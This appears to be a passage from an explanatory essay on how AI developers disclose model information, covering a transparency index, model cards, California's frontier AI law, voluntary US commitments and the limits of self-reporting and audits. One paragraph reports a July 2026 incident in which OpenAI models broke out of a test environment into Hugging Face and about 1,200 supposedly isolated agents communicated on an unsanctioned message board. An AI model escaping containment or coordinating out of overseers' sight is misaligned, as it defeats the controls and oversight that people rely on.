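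Training data was the weakest area. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about its size, languages, subjects or accessibility. Judging by Wan and colleagues' scores, at most two companies, IBM and possibly Writer, disclosed which languages their data contained and in what proportions. A firm could not have learned from the other companies' published documents how much Latvian their training data contained.

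Companies more readily published test results that helped to sell the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only two supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the capability tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

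A point on the Index shows that a company disclosed something specific, but not that the disclosure was true. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the Index and was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter, as the researchers disclose. Signatories of the Code scored 11 points higher on average than non-signatories. The Code appeared too late to have caused this difference, and companies that were already fairly open may have been more willing to sign.

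### Model cards

The usual public document is a model card, which the developer publishes at release to describe the model's purpose, tests and limitations. System cards are similar but cover the whole product around the model, and those for leading models can run to hundreds of pages.

Long documentation can still omit basic information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points in the Index for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report, but that these documents generally omit this information. Six of the 13 companies also had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a software firm to know whether a model card still describes the model it uses.

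Smaller developers, by contrast, leave sections of their model cards blank. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training. They most often skipped the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and a model's weakness in Latvian belongs in one of the last two.

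Cards from different companies are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests and headings. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into a set of trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting, though only the developers can fill those gaps.

### The position in the United States

American rules rely less on confidential files and more on publication, but they cover fewer companies and a narrower range of risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As enacted, it requires them to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk,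 and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The software firm in the example could see whether Latvian was on the Californian list of supported languages. It would not find the 70% figure, because the law's risk requirements concern catastrophes such as mass casualties. But both the firm and the applicant could read the Californian report without asking anyone.

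At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should measure the companies against.

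### Whether this is just another self-report

Providers write all these documents about themselves, so one could object that the documents are no more reliable than a model's answers about itself. The provider chooses the tests, reports the results and earns more if they look good. A model may overstate its ability in Latvian, but it lacks its provider's obvious motive for doing so.

Part of the reply is that providers are accountable for their statements in ways that do not apply to a model's answers. A provider's statement has a date and an author who can be held liable for it, and signatories must keep old versions for ten years, so a false claim is easier to prove than a false answer that a chatbot gave once. Under the Act, the Commission can also fine a provider that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

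Liability takes effect only after somebody discovers a false statement, and it gives companies a reason to disclose less. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, which would help explain why so few companies publish the results of risk tests. A company takes less legal risk by writing "performance may vary by language" than by publishing a figure that turns out to be wrong. The threat of fines therefore needs to be combined with a duty to report specific results, which the form does not impose.

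Outside testing can catch false claims about a model's behaviour. For example, anyone with access to the model can check how well it reads Latvian by asking it a few hundred new questions. New questions avoid the risk that published ones were in the training data. The AI Office can now run such tests itself. But testers can't discover what text the model was trained on or which results the provider left out. Only five of the 13 companies in the Index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

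A case from July 2026 shows why it matters who first reports an incident. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. METR, an independent evaluator, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The investigation and the lawsuit both came after the damage, but the public record no longer consists of the company's account alone.

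An auditor with access to the provider's records can check things that outside tests can't. She can compare the published figures with all the test results and would see, for example, if the provider had measured a score of 70% for Latvian but reported only the average across languages. She can also check the summary of training content against the datasets. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data.

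An audit's value depends on its terms. The companies in the White House accord hire their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The promised standards concern internal controls. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own release procedure, the Latvian figure could still be missing after the audit, because the procedure may never have required anyone to report it.
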